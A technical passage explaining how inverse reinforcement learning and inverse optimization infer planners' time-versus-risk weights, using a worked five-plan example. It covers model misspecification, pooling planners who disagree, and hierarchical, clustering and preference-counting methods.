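A model that assumes people always act optimally can give a wrong answer whenever they don't. The Boltzmann model still recovers the best behaviour as long as the person takes every action with some probability and takes the best actions most often, even if their mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula.

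Recovering the ranking of all possible behaviours is harder than identifying only the best ones. The Boltzmann model can recover the full ranking if its value of β is wrong, but not if it is wrong in any other way. Suppose an operator submits plan A 60% of the time, D 25%, B 10%, C 4% and E 1%. A Boltzmann model with a separate cost for each plan correctly identifies A as the best, but it ranks D above B.

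The tolerance also depends on whether the model can reproduce the observed behaviour. A model with a single w and β cannot match every set of plan frequencies, as a model with a separate cost for each plan could. For example, a planner with a true w of 0.8 might submit A 51% of the time and C 49%. A is still the most common choice, but the best Boltzmann fit puts w at about 0.53, which makes B the lowest-cost plan even though the planner never submits it.

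In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replace the yes-or-no question with a distance between rewards, which is 0 if two rewards rank all behaviours the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. They prove that models in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, cannot guarantee a small error in the inferred reward, even when the observed behaviour differs only slightly from the model's prediction.

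Some people might hardly care about anything. Such a person, with β = 0.01 in the five-plan instance, chooses A with probability 20.7% at w = 1 and 19.5% at w = 0. A small shift in the recorded frequencies could therefore move the fitted w from one end of its range to the other. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that their proof shows a problem only for rewards very close to complete indifference, and that such rewards are probably rare. An operator with β = 2 is far from that case.

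Errors in the model of the environment can do more damage. Many models of step-by-step choice include a discount rate, a factor that shrinks a reward for each step it is delayed. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in this rate can produce a reward almost unrelated to the true one. Suppose the true rate is 0.99. A reward of −990 now and one of 1,000 at the next step then cancel exactly, so adding both doesn't change behaviour, and the data can't rule them out. If the assumed rate is 0.98, the later reward is worth only 980, and the pair leaves a penalty of 10 that could outweigh a real difference of a few units. A similar result holds for errors about where each action leads.

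Such hidden charges and refunds are possible because every step has its own reward. A model with a few fixed features leaves much less room for them. If the analyst overestimates every flight time in the five-plan instance by 10%, the tie between A and B moves only from w = 0.667 to w = 0.645. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of possible rewards can remove some of their negative results, provided the set still includes the true reward.

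The Boltzmann model can be comparatively robust while the problem as a whole is highly sensitive because the positive and negative results use different assumptions and criteria. The positive result compares the model with the assumption of perfect optimality, takes the environment as known, and requires only that the best behaviour be right. The negative results require a small error in the whole ranking, for every possible reward, and some of them allow errors in the environment. The weaker requirement may be enough for an automated planner that only has to propose good plans, but an analyst who wants to know how much an operator dislikes risk needs something closer to the stronger one.

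### Reading short-sightedness as noise

Worst-case theorems don't show how much error to expect in ordinary cases. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this with simulated people, because nobody can observe a real person's true reward. They gave these simulated people several biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and measured how much probability Bayesian inference assigned to the true reward.

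Inference that treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational often did worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. In one example, a small grid has a modest reward nearby and a larger one further away. A person who looks only four steps ahead never considers the distant reward and walks to the near one. The Boltzmann model assumes that the person compared both, so the choice implies that the distant reward can't be much better. An analyst could make the same mistake with the earlier dispatcher, who sends each vehicle to its nearest task, and infer that the afternoon's tasks matter little.

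The model of the bias did not have to be exact. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength still worked much better than assuming Boltzmann noise. So did confusing two forms of short-sightedness: looking only a fixed number of steps ahead and discounting the future too steeply.

Biased behaviour can even be more informative than perfect behaviour, but only if the model of the bias is accurate. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all of them, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about their reward. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed their priorities. Similarly, in the five-plan instance, an error-free planner submits B for every w between 1/3 and 2/3, while a Boltzmann-rational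 planner's mistakes shift gradually with w and so help narrow it down. However, Chan, Critch and Dragan did not test whether anyone could build an accurate model of real people's biases.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a more reassuring guarantee for a learner that chooses the environments in which an expert gives demonstrations. If the expert behaves as assumed, the loss from using the learned reward in any available environment falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. If the expert does not, for instance because the assumed β is wrong, the guarantee still holds with an added error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

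This bound is consistent with the negative theorems because it assumes that the environments are known and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and because it limits how much worse the resulting behaviour is, not how far the weights are from the truth. A small departure from the assumed model therefore adds only a small loss. But a dispatcher who consistently ignores the afternoon's tasks may be far from optimal, and the bound would then allow a large loss.

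## What one set of weights does with planners who disagree

A planner who never makes a mistake can look careless if the data set also includes someone else's plans. Suppose two planners handle the five-plan instance equally often. One has w = 0.8 and always submits A, and the other has w = 0.2 and always submits C. Nobody recorded who made which plan, so the analyst runs a pooled fit, which estimates one set of weights as if one person had made all the plans.

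### Why two good planners can look like one bad one

Equal numbers of As and Cs have the same average features as D, so the suboptimality loss is the same for these two planners as for one person who submits D every time. The Boltzmann likelihood is also the same, because it too depends on the submitted plans only through the sum of their features. This remains true with several instances, because the other terms, the lowest cost and log Z, depend on the feasible plans, not on the submitted ones.

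*An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation* (Babier, Chan and colleagues, 2018) proves that relative gaps and the paper's version of the R²-style measure of fit have the same limitation in linear programs with feasible plans.

In the five-plan instance, the suboptimality loss has its minimum of 1 for any w from 1/3 to 2/3, and it is 1.8 at either planner's true w. Inside that range, the fit predicts B, which nobody submitted.

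The Boltzmann model's expected time and risk must both equal 5. By symmetry w is 0.5, and at that weight A, C and D each cost 5, B costs 4 and E costs 9. For the expected cost to be 5, B must be four times as likely as E, so exp(5β) = 4 and β = (ln 4)/5, or about 0.277. The fitted model gives B a probability of 28% and A, C and D 21.5% each. It gives E, the worst plan for both planners, a probability of 7%.

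A margin loss depends on more than the average features, because which rivals need a margin depends on the submitted plan. With weights a on time and b on risk, A falls short of a one-unit lead over B by 1 − 2a + 4b, and C falls short by 1 + 4a − 2b. The average loss is therefore at least 1 + a + b, and it is smallest when both weights are zero. If the weights must sum to 1, every w from 1/3 to 2/3 fits equally well. Ten copies of D give the same results in both cases, so the dependence on individual plans makes no difference here.

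### What the distance loss adds

The residual of the distance loss does distinguish the two cases. For a single predicted plan, the average squared distance to the submitted plans is the squared distance to their average plus their spread around it. The spread doesn't depend on the weights, so the best prediction is B in both cases. But the As and Cs have a spread of 18 and the Ds have none, so the residual is 20 for the two planners and 2 for the person who always submits D.

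| Fit | Half As, half Cs | All Ds |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimality loss | w from 1/3 to 2/3, loss 1 | Same |
| Boltzmann | w = 0.5, β = 0.277 | Same |
| Unit margin, free scale | Both weights zero, loss 1 | Same |
| Distance, one predicted plan | B, residual 20 | B, residual 2 |

If the loss can match each submission to the nearest of several tied plans, as in Aswani and colleagues' version, the fitted weight moves to a value where plans tie. At w = 2/3, A matches exactly and C is nearest to B, so the residual falls to 10. Setting w = 1/3 gives the same residual with the roles reversed. Either weight fits one planner perfectly and treats everything the other submitted as noise.

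Fitting one set of weights to everyone's plans can even reverse what people wanted. *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (Dong and Zeng, 2018) gives an example in which everyone wants two quantities to be small, but people differ in which one matters more. The feasible set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−0.2, 1.2) and (1.2, −0.2). One group chooses points along the edge from (0, 0) to (−0.2, 1.2), and the other along the edge from (0, 0) to (1.2, −0.2).

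The average choice, (0.375, 0.375), lies inside the triangle, where a point is optimal only if all the weights are zero. If the prediction has to lie on the boundary, the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5), on the far edge. That point is optimal only for someone who wants both quantities to be large. Requiring non-negative weights that are not all zero rules this out, but each of the best remaining fits matches one group exactly and contradicts the other.

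### Disagreement that looks like carelessness

An analyst who saw only β = 0.277 would probably conclude that the planner hardly looked at the costs. Recording who made each plan and estimating a separate β for each person doesn't help if the fit still has a single w. At w = 0.8, the first planner always submits the best plan, so the best β for that planner is infinite. C costs 6.8, more than the average of 5.6 over the five plans, so the best β for the second planner is zero, which means choosing at random.

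This solution gives one A and one C a joint probability of 20%, compared with less than 5% when both planners have β = 0.277. Treating one of two error-free planners as random therefore fits the data much better. The data don't determine which planner that is, because any w below 1/3 fits equally well with the planners' roles swapped.

Choice modellers face the same difficulty. *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) discusses models in which the overall size of the weights varies between people, which is equivalent to varying β. If people also differ in their relative priorities, these models attribute some of that difference to variation in size. Someone whose choices depend mainly on factors outside the model also gets small weights, however carefully they choose. For example, an operator who plans mostly around fuel would look careless in a model that includes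 only time and risk.

A large distance residual is ambiguous too, because one planner who chooses at random between A and C produces the same 20. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous choices between two options can't resolve this ambiguity. An even split between A and C could come from people who each choose at random, from two groups that each always choose the same option, or from people who have no preference but must submit something.

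Repeated answers from the same people help separate persistent disagreement from random choice. With the two error-free planners, two submissions drawn at random from the pool differ half the time, but two from the same person never do. If everyone chose at random, both rates would be one half. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two rates measures how much of the disagreement is persistent. Repeated answers can't distinguish random choice from indifference. Doing that requires letting people answer that they have no preference.

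### Whoever submits more plans has more influence

A pooled fit counts each plan equally, regardless of who submitted it. If the first planner submits six As and the second submits four Cs, the suboptimality fit moves to exactly w = 2/3, where A ties with B. It stays there even with 99 As and one C, so a small majority has the same effect as an overwhelming one.

The Boltzmann fit is more sensitive to the mix of As and Cs. Time and risk add up to 10 for each of A, C and D, so β stays at 0.277 over the range below, but w changes quickly.

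| Share of As | Fitted w | Lowest-cost plan |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | B |
| 56% | 0.67 | A and B tie |
| 60% | 0.78 | A |
| 67% | 0.98 | A |

With β so low, costs barely affect the predicted frequencies, so w must change a lot to explain a small majority. When two thirds of the plans are As, the fitted w is more extreme than either planner's own. At w = 0.98, saving one unit of time is worth about 50 units of risk. The first planner would accept at most 4 units, and the second at most a quarter of a unit. An automated planner with these weights could therefore choose a plan that both people consider worse than an available alternative.

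This can happen with other pooled fits as well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews a theorem about linear scores fitted to people's comparisons of pairs of options. For a wide class of losses, the fitted scores can rank one option above another even when everyone prefers the second. The same few weights have to account for every comparison, so comparisons that are numerous or have large differences in features can outweigh a unanimous one.

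Mission size also affects how much each planner influences the fit. Suppose both planners submit the same number of plans, but the second planner's missions have twice the time and risk of the first's. Between w = 1/3 and w = 2/3, the gap is 4 − 6w for each A and 12w − 4 for each of the larger Cs. Their sum is 6w, which is smallest at w = 1/3, so the fit moves there. Using relative gaps cancels the difference in size, and all weights from 1/3 to 2/3 fit equally well again.

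An analyst can give each person the same total weight to correct for unequal numbers of plans, or give reliable people more influence. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024), the shared weights match an average of the demonstrators' features in which people with a higher β count for more. The method also lets each demonstrator's weights deviate from the shared ones. Without such deviations, someone's estimated reliability can depend on whose priorities the shared weights reflect, as the example with one w and two βs illustrates.

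### A compromise can be a good policy

Kitaoka calls the weights that a suboptimality fit learns from imperfect plans "compromise weights". When two planners disagree, the result may also be a reasonable compromise in the ordinary sense. Under each planner's own weights, B costs 0.8 more than their favourite plan. A costs no more than the first planner's favourite, but 3.6 more than the second's. B therefore has the lowest total cost for the pair and the smallest loss for whoever is worse off.

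The value w = 0.5 can also be justified without this list of plans. Because costs are linear in the weights, a plan's cost at w = 0.5 is the average of its costs at 0.8 and 0.2. The best plan at w = 0.5 therefore minimises the planners' average cost in any instance. The justification assumes that a unit of cost matters equally to both planners, which can't be confirmed from their plans.

The plans also don't show how much each person loses in a compromise. Someone who always submits A could have any w from 2/3 to 1, so their loss from getting B instead could be anywhere from 0 to 2. Halpern and colleagues describe a related limit for Boltzmann-type choices between pairs of options. The more reliably people pick the option they prefer, the less their choices show about how strongly they prefer it. In the worst case, the best option's average value to the group exceeds that of the option with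 the highest fitted score by a factor that grows at least in proportion to β.

A good compromise plan may not exist. If B were unavailable, A, C and D would all cost 5 at w = 0.5. The pooled suboptimality loss would be zero, so the fit would look perfect even though neither planner has those weights. A solver could return any of the three plans. D costs each planner 1.8 more than their favourite, while A costs one planner nothing extra and the other 3.6 more. A rule based only on total extra cost ranks A and D equally, but a rule that gives priority to the worse-off planner selects D.

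If both planners had w = 0.5 and submitted A or C because they didn't care which, A would be as good as D for everyone. Halpern and colleagues report that indifference can't be distinguished from an even split between strong opposing preferences with only one comparison per person. Two are enough under some conditions.

Pooling comparisons tends to favour compromises more directly than pooling submitted plans. The Bradley-Terry model is the Boltzmann model for choices between two options. If every plan can have its own score and the data cover all pairs equally, the fitted scores rank plans by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a plan wins. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves this for data with hidden context, such as who made each choice.

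If the two planners compared all five plans, B would win 75% of its comparisons, A and C 62.5% each, D 50% and E none. B comes first because it is second on both planners' lists. Critics of the Borda count object that it favors bland options nobody minds over distinctive ones some people strongly support.

Babier and colleagues tested pooling as a way to build consensus in radiotherapy planning. For each of 87 patients with throat cancer, they used eight machine-learning predictions of a suitable dose in place of eight planners. With relative gaps, 61% of the pooled treatment plans met every clinical criterion that the patient's real plan had met. When plans were fitted to a single prediction, that share ranged from 45% to 81%, depending on the prediction. Dropping weaker predictions and pooling only four raised the pooled result to 84%.

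They assume the decision-makers share a goal and differ only in how they pursue it. Averaging can then cancel individual biases, and doctors can judge the result against criteria everyone accepts. The planners with w = 0.8 and w = 0.2 share no such standard, so there is no true w for their average to approach.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the central difficulty with varied human feedback is deciding what to estimate. An analyst may be content with w = 0.5 as a default setting for a shared fleet, but should not use it to predict what the planners will do next. In the earlier choice between H (time 2, risk 5) and J (time 3, risk 2), w = 0.5 selects J. The second planner would submit J, but the first would submit H. J is still easy to defend as a shared plan, because it is only 0.2 worse than H by the first planner's weighting, while H is 2.2 worse than J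 by the second's.

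## Estimating separate weights for each kind of planner

If one set of weights cannot describe planners who disagree, the obvious remedy is to fit several. The method depends on whether the data set records who made each plan. In the examples below, the fast planner has w = 0.8 and the cautious planner has w = 0.2.

### When every plan has a name on it

If each plan is labeled with its planner's name, an analyst can fit weights for each planner separately. The fast planner's choices of A then no longer conflict with the cautious planner's choices of C, and neither planner looks careless.

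However, each separate fit has less data. Suppose ten planners made ten plans each and there are five unknown parameters. The error-free guarantee of Fatemi and colleagues then requires at least 15 plans from each person, so it covers none of the ten fits. A pooled fit could use all hundred plans, but only by assuming that the ten people want the same thing.

Hierarchical models lie between these two options. They assume that each person's weights come from a common distribution, and they estimate that distribution along with the individual weights. If the distribution and the errors are roughly normal, the estimate for one person is

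(τ² × own estimate + s² × group mean) / (τ² + s²),

where τ is the standard deviation of weights between people and s is the standard error of the person's own estimate. Say the group mean is 0.5, τ is 0.1, and one planner's plans suggest w = 0.8 with a standard error of 0.1. The model then settles on 0.65, halfway between the two. Four times as many plans would halve the standard error and move the estimate to 0.74, and sixteen times as many would move it to 0.78. People with few plans borrow from their colleagues, and people with many plans keep their own weights. The mixed logit models that Hess and Train discuss are hierarchical models of this kind.

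These models need plans from several people to estimate τ. They also need more than one plan from some of those people to separate lasting differences between people from day-to-day variation.

The shape of the common distribution matters too. If half the planners have w = 0.8 and half have w = 0.2, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3. A normal distribution with those values puts about 42% of planners between 1/3 and 2/3, so it predicts B for many new planners, although nobody in the data chose it. Using a distribution with two peaks would avoid this, and amounts to assuming two kinds of planner.

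### A shared goal plus a personal style

People may agree on the main goal and differ only in how they pursue it. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, build this into the model:

reward for strategy i = shared task reward + αᵢ × reward specific to strategy i.

αᵢ sets the weight of the strategy-specific reward. The fit penalises large strategy-specific rewards, so what the demonstrators have in common tends to end up in the shared reward. Both rewards are neural networks, so the analyst doesn't have to choose features.

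Chen and colleagues compared the method with AIRL, an earlier technique that learns a single reward. In one simulation, 20 artificial demonstrators balanced a pole on a cart, some leaning it left and some right. The shared reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true task reward, against 0.51 for AIRL trained on everyone's demonstrations. In a harder simulation, where a one-legged robot either hopped or crawled, the correlations were 0.94 for the shared reward and 0.89 for AIRL. The strategy-specific rewards were less accurate. For the pole, their average correlation with the true ones was 0.78, compared with 0.64 when AIRL learned from each strategy separately.

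Ten people also guided a robot arm through three table tennis strokes. After half an hour of training per stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls. This shows that the learned behaviour works, but it doesn't show that the split between task and style is correct, because nobody knows the true rewards behind human strokes.

The method needs a label for the strategy behind each demonstration, and it assumes that everyone puts the task ahead of their style. That is reasonable in table tennis, where everyone wants to return the ball. The meaning of the shared part is less clear for planners who trade time against risk in opposite directions. With a squared penalty, the shared w would be 0.5 for one fast and one cautious planner, and 0.65 for three fast planners and one cautious one. Each value is an average of the weights in the sample and may not describe any planner's goal. *Inverse Reinforcement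 Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* presents a more recent method that lets each person's weights deviate from shared ones, and it raises the same question.

### Grouping plans by the weights that explain them

If the plans come without planner names or group labels, the analyst has to find the groups as well as their weights. Ordinary clustering groups similar plans, but planners with different priorities can produce similar plans when they are solving different problem instances.

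Shahmoradi and Lee (2021), in *Optimality-Based Clustering*, illustrate this with three people who each choose two quantities and want both to be large. The first two people face limits of 1.5 on the first quantity and 1 on the second, and they choose (1.2, 1.2) and (1.5, 0.6). The first person's second quantity is slightly over its limit because of noise. The third person faces limits of 2.5 on both quantities and chooses (2.5, 0.3). Grouping by priorities would put the second and third people together, because both pushed the first quantity to its limit, while the first person pushed the second quantity. K-means, a standard method that groups points around their averages, instead puts the first two people together because their choices are close.

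Optimality-based clustering therefore searches for the groups and their weights together. For a chosen number of groups, it assigns each plan to a group and gives each group one set of weights, so that every plan is close to an optimal plan under its group's weights. Ties cause problems here too. If only the second quantity has weight, the first person's optimal choices include (0, 1), which is far from (1.2, 1.2). To guard against this, Shahmoradi and Lee measure the distance to the farthest of the tied plans and minimise the largest such distance in the data set.

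They compared the joint search with two shortcuts. One groups similar decisions before fitting weights to each group, and the other fits weights to each decision before grouping similar weights. The table gives the largest distance between an observed decision and a predicted one.

| Simulated data | Fit, then group | Group, then fit | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 people, different constraints | 14.7 | 11.7 | 1.9 |
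| 130 people, different constraints | 17.9 | 16.3 | 2.0 |
| 40 people, same constraints | 3.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Grouping people first works almost as well as the joint search when everyone faces the same constraints, because similar decisions then usually reflect similar priorities. The joint search is far better when constraints differ, as they do between missions, but it took 72 minutes for the 130 people, compared with 9 minutes for grouping first.

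Fitting weights before grouping people does badly partly because a single plan rarely determines its weights, so two people with the same priorities can get different fitted values. Averaging the weights within a group can then make the fit worse. If one w explains plan A and another explains plan C, their average may explain only plan B.

In a second test, Shahmoradi and Lee simulated the diets of 20 people with different nutritional limits and looked for four groups. The joint search kept every predicted diet within one serving of the observed one for each type of food, which was the most noise they had added. Grouping first had a largest error of 4.3 servings, and fitting first had one of 10.3. The simulated people did not come from a few known groups, so neither test measures whether the method finds the right groups.

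Minimising the largest distance also gives a single slip a lot of influence. If 50 As, 49 Cs and one D are split into three groups, the best solution gives D its own group, with w near 0.5, because that reduces the largest distance, measured on time and risk, from 4.2 to 1.4. An analyst could easily mistake this group for a third kind of planner. The method also requires linear forward problems, which excludes most vehicle assignments.

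*You Are What You Eat* (Ahmadi, Dai and Ghobadi, 2022) applies a similar combination to food diaries from a US national survey. Most respondents broke the guidelines of a diet for high blood pressure, so recommendations based on ordinary clustering would repeat their unhealthy habits. The paper's method gives each group a diet that satisfies the guidelines and is optimal under that group's inferred preferences. The same approach could give a group of operators a plan that reflects their priorities without copying a habit that breaks a safety rule.

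### Expectation-maximisation

The methods above place each plan in exactly one group. In 2011, Babes and colleagues used probabilities instead, in what researchers call multiple-intention inverse reinforcement learning. They assumed that each demonstration comes from one of several groups, each with its own reward weights, and that people choose actions by a Boltzmann rule. Their algorithm, expectation-maximisation, alternates between two calculations:

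1. Given the current weights and the share of demonstrations in each group, compute the probability that each demonstration came from each group.
2. Refit each group's weights, counting every demonstration in proportion to that probability, and reset the shares.

Suppose the data contain six As and four Cs, β is 2, and the search starts with two equal groups at w = 0.6 and w = 0.4. Under the model, A has a probability of 28% at w = 0.6 and 2.5% at w = 0.4. Each A therefore has a 92% probability of belonging to the group at 0.6, and each C has the same probability of belonging to the other group. Refitting moves the weights to 0.85 and 0.23 and the groups' shares to 58% and 42%. In the next round, each plan's probability of belonging to its group rises above 99.9%, and the shares become 60% and 40%.

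The planners are now grouped correctly, but the estimated weights have moved to 1 and 0, past the true values of 0.8 and 0.2. The earlier Boltzmann fit to ten As overshot in the same way. More varied instances would bring the estimates closer to the true values.

The result also depends on the starting weights. If both groups start at w = 0.5, every plan is equally likely to come from either group, so both refits give w = 0.58 and the groups never separate. Analysts therefore run the algorithm from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

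Partial labels help a great deal. If the analyst knows that one person made three plans, but not which group that person belongs to, the analyst can multiply the probabilities of the three plans under each group. In the first round, one A favours the group at 0.6 by 11 to 1, and three As from one person favour it by more than 1,300 to 1. A slip such as D hardly matters, because D has the same probability at w = 0.8 as at w = 0.2.

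Babes and colleagues' algorithm needs the number of groups in advance. A year later, Choi and Kim removed this requirement by adding a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of groups. Under this prior, each new demonstration joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant. If the constant is 1, the expected number of groups is about three for ten demonstrations, five for a hundred and seven or eight for a thousand. The data then raise or lower these numbers. Because a few unusual plans can be enough to create a new group, a small group may not represent a distinct kind of planner.

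### A distribution of weights instead of groups

Priorities may also vary smoothly, without distinct groups. Dong and Zeng estimate that spread directly. They argue that attributing all of it to noise distorts the inference when people are making different trade-offs. In their triangle example, two groups who wanted small quantities looked, when combined, like one person who wanted large ones.

Inverse multiobjective optimization compares each observed plan with the whole set of efficient plans. A plan is efficient if no other plan is at least as good on every feature and better on one. In the five-plan instance, only A, B and C are efficient. The loss is the squared distance from the observed plan to the nearest efficient plan. Five As and five Cs therefore have zero loss, whereas a fit with one predicted plan left an average squared distance of 20. Each D still has a loss of 2, because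 no trade-off between time and risk explains it.

When a problem is too large to list every efficient plan, Dong and Zeng spread sample weights evenly over the possible range, solve the forward problem for each, and match every observed decision to the nearest solution. They then estimate the distribution of weights by counting the matches for each sample weight.

The method can also estimate unknown parts of the objectives or constraints by alternating between matching decisions to solutions and refitting the unknown parts. The refit uses only the average and size of each matched group, so the amount of computation depends on the number of sample weights rather than the number of decisions.

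In one simulation, 10,000 investors traded expected return against risk. Their weights on return had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The method estimated these as 0.501 and 0.101 without being given the weights or the returns of five of the eight assets. This was a favourable case, because the only error in the data came from rounding.

A second simulation used 50,000 noisy decisions from people whose weights were spread evenly. The estimated distribution was roughly even in the middle but not at the ends, where constraints led people with different weights to the same decision. In the five-plan instance, this happens across the whole range of weights. With six As and four Cs, 60% of the plans fit a w of at least 2/3 and 40% fit a w of at most 1/3, but we can't tell how the weights are distributed within those ranges.

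If the objectives are unknown, the weights may not have a fixed meaning. Dong and Zeng give two pairs of objectives that have the same efficient decisions, yet a person whose weight on the first objective is 0.5 under one pair has a weight of 0.6 under the other. Dong and Zeng prove that the method recovers each person's weights only if the data have no noise, different objectives lead to different efficient sets, and different weights lead to different decisions. Vehicle assignments don't meet the last condition, because different weights can lead to the same assignment.

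Fitting separate weights can also lead to the opposite error from blaming everything on noise, which is to mistake noise for real differences in priorities. Suppose a single planner with w = 0.5 submits B nine times in ten and slips to A or C the rest of the time. Because A and C are both efficient plans, the method fits them with no loss and attributes a tenth of the plans to people with extreme priorities. Names on the plans would reveal the mistake by showing that they all came from one person.

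Dong and Zeng (2020), in *Inverse Multiobjective Optimization Through Online Learning*, adapted the method to decisions that arrive one at a time. Each update balances fitting the latest decision against staying close to the previous estimate. Under strong conditions on the objectives, the average loss after T decisions approaches that of the best fixed estimate at a rate of 1/√T. They also note that one customer's preferences can shift over time, so different weights in a data set may come from the same person.

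### How many preferences are there?

Adding groups always improves the fit to existing data. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, asks when the improvement is good evidence of another preference. In Liang's model, a person or population has a small number of preferences, each a strict ranking of the options. Each choice follows one of these preferences, apart from occasional errors.

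The method charges a price for each preference and for each choice that none of the preferences explains. It picks the number of preferences k that minimises

k + λ × (choices that k preferences leave unexplained).

A further preference is therefore worth adding only if it explains at least 1/λ more choices. If 1/λ is 2, a single D among nine As is treated as an error, because a second preference would explain only one more choice. With five As and five Cs, a second preference explains five more choices, so it is worth adding.

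Liang illustrates the method with diners who choose among ten dishes. If frog legs are on the menu, the diners infer that the chef is skilled and prefer dishes that are hard to cook. Otherwise they prefer easy ones. They also make occasional mistakes, and the analyst doesn't know what the frog legs mean to them.

| Preferences | Choices explained | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | |
| 2 | 93% | 46 points |
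| 3 | 96% | 3 points |
| 4 | 99.5% | 3 points |
| 5 | 99.7% | 0.2 points |
| 6 | 99.96% | 0.2 points |

An analyst who assumes a single preference, as the Houtman-Maks index does, would count 53% of the choices as errors, although the diners usually got what they wanted. Allowing no errors would lead the analyst to infer six preferences, most of which would describe mistakes. Any penalty per added preference between about 3% and 46% of the choices gives the right answer, two. Because this range is wide, the answer doesn't depend on finely tuning the penalty.

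The method finds the true number with probability approaching 1 as data grow if the price, as a share of all choices, lies between

p and d × (1 − p)ᴷ.

Here p is the largest probability of an error, K is the true number of preferences, and d measures how often they visibly conflict. To find d, the analyst forms as many non-overlapping sets of K error-free choices as possible, where each set needs K different preferences to explain it, and divides the number of sets by the total number of error-free choices. If 60% of the error-free plans are As and 40% are Cs, each C can pair with an A, so d is 0.4. With a 5% error rate, any penalty between 5% and 36% of the plans then works.

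If only 2% of the plans are Cs, d is 0.02 and no price satisfies the condition, because slips could be more common than the cautious planner's choices. If the two planners never face a choice on which they differ, d is zero and more data doesn't help. The condition also becomes harder to meet as K grows, because d can't exceed 1/K. The error rate can be at most about 10% with five preferences and about 5% with ten. Liang notes that a better proof might relax these limits.

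With real data, nobody knows p or d in advance, so a rule of thumb is to set the penalty for each added preference slightly above a plausible error rate. Liang applied this to the milk purchases of 500 Danish households, which Crawford and Pendakur had found that five preferences could fully explain. One preference leaves 179 households unexplained, and two leave 79. At an assumed error rate of about 5%, the method selects three preferences. All five could be genuine only if no more than 1.6% of the choices were errors, so Liang suggests that the last two mostly capture mistakes.

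### Different preferences behind the same choices

Knowing how many preferences there are is not enough to identify them. Liang proves that choices without labels can never identify a set of three or more rankings, even with no errors, and can identify a pair only if each ranking puts the other's favourite last. The fast and cautious planners in the five-plan instance don't meet this condition, because both rank E last.

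To see how the proof works, suppose one person's favourite is A and another person ranks B first and A second. If we move A to the bottom of the second person's ranking, the rankings still explain every choice, because the first person's ranking already accounts for any choice of A.

The problem remains even when every ranking is a weighted sum of time and risk. Suppose two planners have w = 0.8 and w = 0.6 and choose from various subsets of the five plans. A model with w = 0.8 and w = 0.4 explains every choice they could make, because the planner at 0.6 chooses B when it is available, as would a planner at 0.4, and otherwise makes the same choices as the planner at 0.8. A fit judged only by its number of weights and unexplained choices therefore does not show whether the second planner puts more weight on time or on risk.

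The wrong model does allow planners to choose C when the only alternative is A, which never happens. Liang uses this in a second method, which penalizes a set of preferences for each distinct choice it allows instead of for each preference it contains. With enough data and few enough errors, the method recovers exactly which choices the true preferences allow. This is enough to predict what the planners might do, but still not to identify what each planner wants.

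If each choice is labeled with a known context, such as the operator's name or the type of mission, the analyst can assign a preference to each context and penalize the number of different preferences. The penalty determines how far to merge the separate fits described at the start of this section. Liang tested the idea on simulated data with only 20 choices to learn from. With two contexts and opposite preferences, the method correctly predicted 78% to 95% of new choices, depending on the size of the penalty, compared with 47% for a single preference. With five contexts that all shared one preference, it predicted 77% to 84%, compared with 64% without a penalty. The smallest nonzero penalty did best in the first test and worst in the second, so the size of the penalty still matters when there is little data.

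### Using the groups to propose plans

If an operator's group is known, an automated planner can use that group's weights. For a new operator, it can start from the group shares and update them after each plan. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 2, one submission of A multiplies the odds in favour of the fast group by more than 1,300. That factor is too large if people sometimes click on the wrong row. Under the earlier tremble model, it is only 16. It would be wise to wait for a few more plans before relying on the classification.

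A fleet may also need one plan for everybody. Proposing the larger group's favourite is simple but can be much worse for the others. If 60% of planners are fast and 40% are cautious, A is on average 1.44 worse than each planner's favourite, while B is only 0.8 worse. Averaging the groups' weights in proportion to their size gives w = 0.56, which selects B. The average selects A only when more than about 78% of planners are fast.

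A pooled Boltzmann fit to the same mix of plans gave w = 0.78 and selected A, exaggerating a small majority. Grouping first avoids this and lets the analyst decide openly how much each group should count, for example by number of people rather than plans. However, a false group of slips would pull the average towards priorities that nobody has.

If an operator has time to choose, the planner can show one plan for each group and perhaps a compromise, with the time and risk of each. An operator who sees A, B and C does not have to accept anyone else's trade-off, and a plan from a false group takes only a moment to consider. The choice also becomes a new demonstration labelled with the operator's name. But a list built from weights will never include the plan with time 7 and risk 3, even if the operator would prefer it to A, B and C, so operators also need a way to edit the proposals.

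## Results with human planners

Most of the tests so far used simulated planners whose weights were known. Studies with people have to check the fit against something else, such as the person's next plan or what they say matters to them.

### Learning an air planner's priorities

LEAP, a project for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, learned from how an expert reordered a list of proposed plans. Yaman, Eskridge and colleagues describe in *Nudging Automated Planners with Learned User Preferences* (2024) how LEAP steered an existing cargo-flight planner without changing the planner's code.

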